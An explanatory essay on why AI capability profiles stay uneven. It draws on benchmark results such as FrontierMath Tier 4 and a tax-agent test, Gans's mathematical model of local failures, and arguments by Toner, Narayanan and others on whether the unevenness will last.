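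FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a skill can improve when answers are easy to check. The problems are extremely hard, but a program can verify the final answers. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the test in July 2025, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98% and describes as the test's ceiling.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But errors can't explain most of the rise, because a perfect model would have scored 58% on the original Tier 4 even if 42% of its problems had been impossible to get right. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to pretraining and alignment work as well as reinforcement learning, so we can't attribute the whole gain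 to checkable rewards.

Astra does far worse at tax work, where much of the job is deciding what matters. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files and requires them to notice issues the client may have missed. Astra passed 4.8% of its attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%. The standard is strict, since an attempt must reach 95% on the grading criteria to pass. Surge AI is also a company reporting on its own test.

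One set of tax results also can't show how fast models are improving. The Remote Labor Index is more useful for that. Scores on it rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months, much more slowly than scores on Tier 4.

It is less clear whether training on mathematics and code improves other skills. The higher scores for understanding other minds in Zhou and colleagues' profiles are only tentative evidence that it does. The two Qwen models suggest that the training can even harm performance on some visual tasks, though they may differ in more than their reasoning training. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* also found that letting models think didn't stop them from favouring round numbers when reading measuring instruments. The benefits may carry over mainly to problems that a model can work through in words.

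A gap can persist because the answers are hard to check, or just because developers haven't made closing it a priority. Clock reading seems to be an example of the second. A program can draw a million clocks and record the right time for each, so the skill is well suited to training on checkable answers. Fu and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would soon fix the weakness, but Sol and Opus 5 still misread many clocks in 2026, probably because developers had more valuable skills to work on.

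### Gans's model of local failures

Developers can't work on every weakness separately, so it matters what happens to the others as a system learns more. Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, studies this mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer varies erratically along the line, following a random path called a Brownian motion. An AI system has the right answers at randomly scattered points and makes the best possible estimate between them.

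For a task at a distance d from one known point, in a gap of length X, the expected squared error is:

error = d × (X − d) / X

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2. Two tasks close together can therefore have very different errors if one is next to a known point, which is how the model produces local inconsistency.

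Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, a user whose tasks fall anywhere on the line will land in long gaps more often than the average gap length suggests. If the points are placed randomly, the typical task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

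In this model, scaling up an AI system means adding more known points. This never increases the error anywhere on the line, and doubling the density of points halves the average error. But the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. With twice as many pylons, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and people crossing it still walk 80% of the distance on the long ones. The errors in the middle of the spans fall from 0.5 and 2 to 0.25 and 1, so the error on the long spans is still four times as large. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores improve.

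Relative unevenness explains less than it seems to, because users care whether an error is too large for their purpose, not about ratios. Gans gives the example of someone who accepts only spans under 6 metres. That person should avoid the original bridge unless they can see which spans are short, but after the doubling every span is safe for them. The bridge is as uneven as before in relative terms, but only people with stricter requirements would still find dangerous spans.

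The constant ratio also depends on the assumption that new knowledge arrives at random. A developer who collects users' complaints and trains on them fills the largest gaps, which makes coverage more even, whereas one who trains mainly on mathematics adds knowledge where there is already plenty. Gans treats making coverage more even as a separate way to improve a system, and accepts that uneven coverage could leave some regions hard even at a very large scale. His model gives a good reason not to expect scaling alone to smooth a profile, but what developers choose to work on could make the profile more or less even.

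### A rising floor and a shrinking spread

A system's capability floor can rise while its profile stays as uneven as before. The spread can also shrink without any improvement in the weakest ability. These are invented profiles of a system with three abilities, measured in standard deviations from the human average, with the jaggedness index as the measure of spread:

| | Planning | Vision | Mathematics | Floor | Spread |
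|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.63 |
| Everything improves equally | −1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.63 |
| Only mathematics gets worse | −2 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1.25 |

If every ability kept rising together, the system would eventually match people at everything while remaining just as jagged. The last row could describe a cheaper version that lost some of its mathematical skill, so its smoother profile would not be a sign of progress.

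Real profiles have changed in different ways. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' profiles, so the lowest score did not change. GPT-5 was more capable but also more uneven, as the standard deviation of the ten scores grew from 2.7 to 3.1 points. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the lowest score rose and the spread shrank, though Morris and colleagues compared those models on only two tests.

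### Will the unevenness last?

In an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that AI may keep getting better and still be bad at important things. Her first reason is that some tasks are hard to verify, such as planning events and choosing summer camps for several children.

Another reason is that much of what people know at work is hard to put into a context window. A programmer can paste in the code, but a colleague of Toner's who manages finances at Georgetown has to deal with awkward websites and outdated guidance, and know whom to ask for an exception. Toner also expects slower progress in settings where somebody is trying to make the AI fail, as in military work, than in a research group where everyone wants it to succeed.

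Physical experience may matter even for work that people can do remotely. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds and adjusts his own equipment. A senior scientist could advise him by video call, but Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI giving such advice well without decades of tinkering in a lab.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he found agents that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because an agent writing a report doesn't take actions in the world that would be costly if mistaken.

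Some of these arguments concern where people can use AI rather than what it can do. A system equally capable at every task would still be safer to use for drafting reports than for spending money, and even a brilliant new employee wouldn't know Georgetown's finance websites. Toner and Narayanan therefore make a strong case that AI's usefulness will stay uneven, and a somewhat weaker case that its abilities will.

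Morris and colleagues also expect abilities to remain jagged. Closing one large gap evidently doesn't close all the others. Mollick points out in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025) that models had become good at very hard mathematics, until recently a famous weakness, but were still bad at fairly simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. In the shop experiment that Toner describes, Anthropic's Claude was offered $100 for drinks that cost $15 and didn't take the money.

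People who argue that jaggedness is temporary mainly expect that AI will eventually do AI research, and that it will then find and remove its own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning until no relative deficits remain. Others expect AI systems that can replace any remote worker without special arrangements, which would also require most of the gaps to close. Toner's clearest example of such optimism is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner that labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Because the chart uses a single line, it can't represent a system that performs like a researcher in some respects and like a preschooler in others.

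Automated research would probably work well on neglected gaps. Human researchers have little time to spend on teaching models to read clock faces, but a thousand AI researchers could generate pictures of clocks, train a model on them and check the results without help. Automated research would be less effective where success is hard to recognize. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested didn't recognize the weak ideas in their own papers, and agents like them would be poor judges of whether a new training method had improved a model's judgment. That could change if judgment improves along with other abilities, or if someone finds a good way to measure it.

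Toner allows that AI could end up better than people at most or all things. She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box, where the temperature eventually evens out but swirls of hot and cold remain for a long time. She therefore disagrees with the optimists mostly about how long the uneven period will last and how much will happen during it. If automated research starts to close the gaps, it should first close those that take few resources to close and are easy to check, such as clock reading. Gaps in skills such as business strategy, where a single result can take years, would probably be among the last to close.
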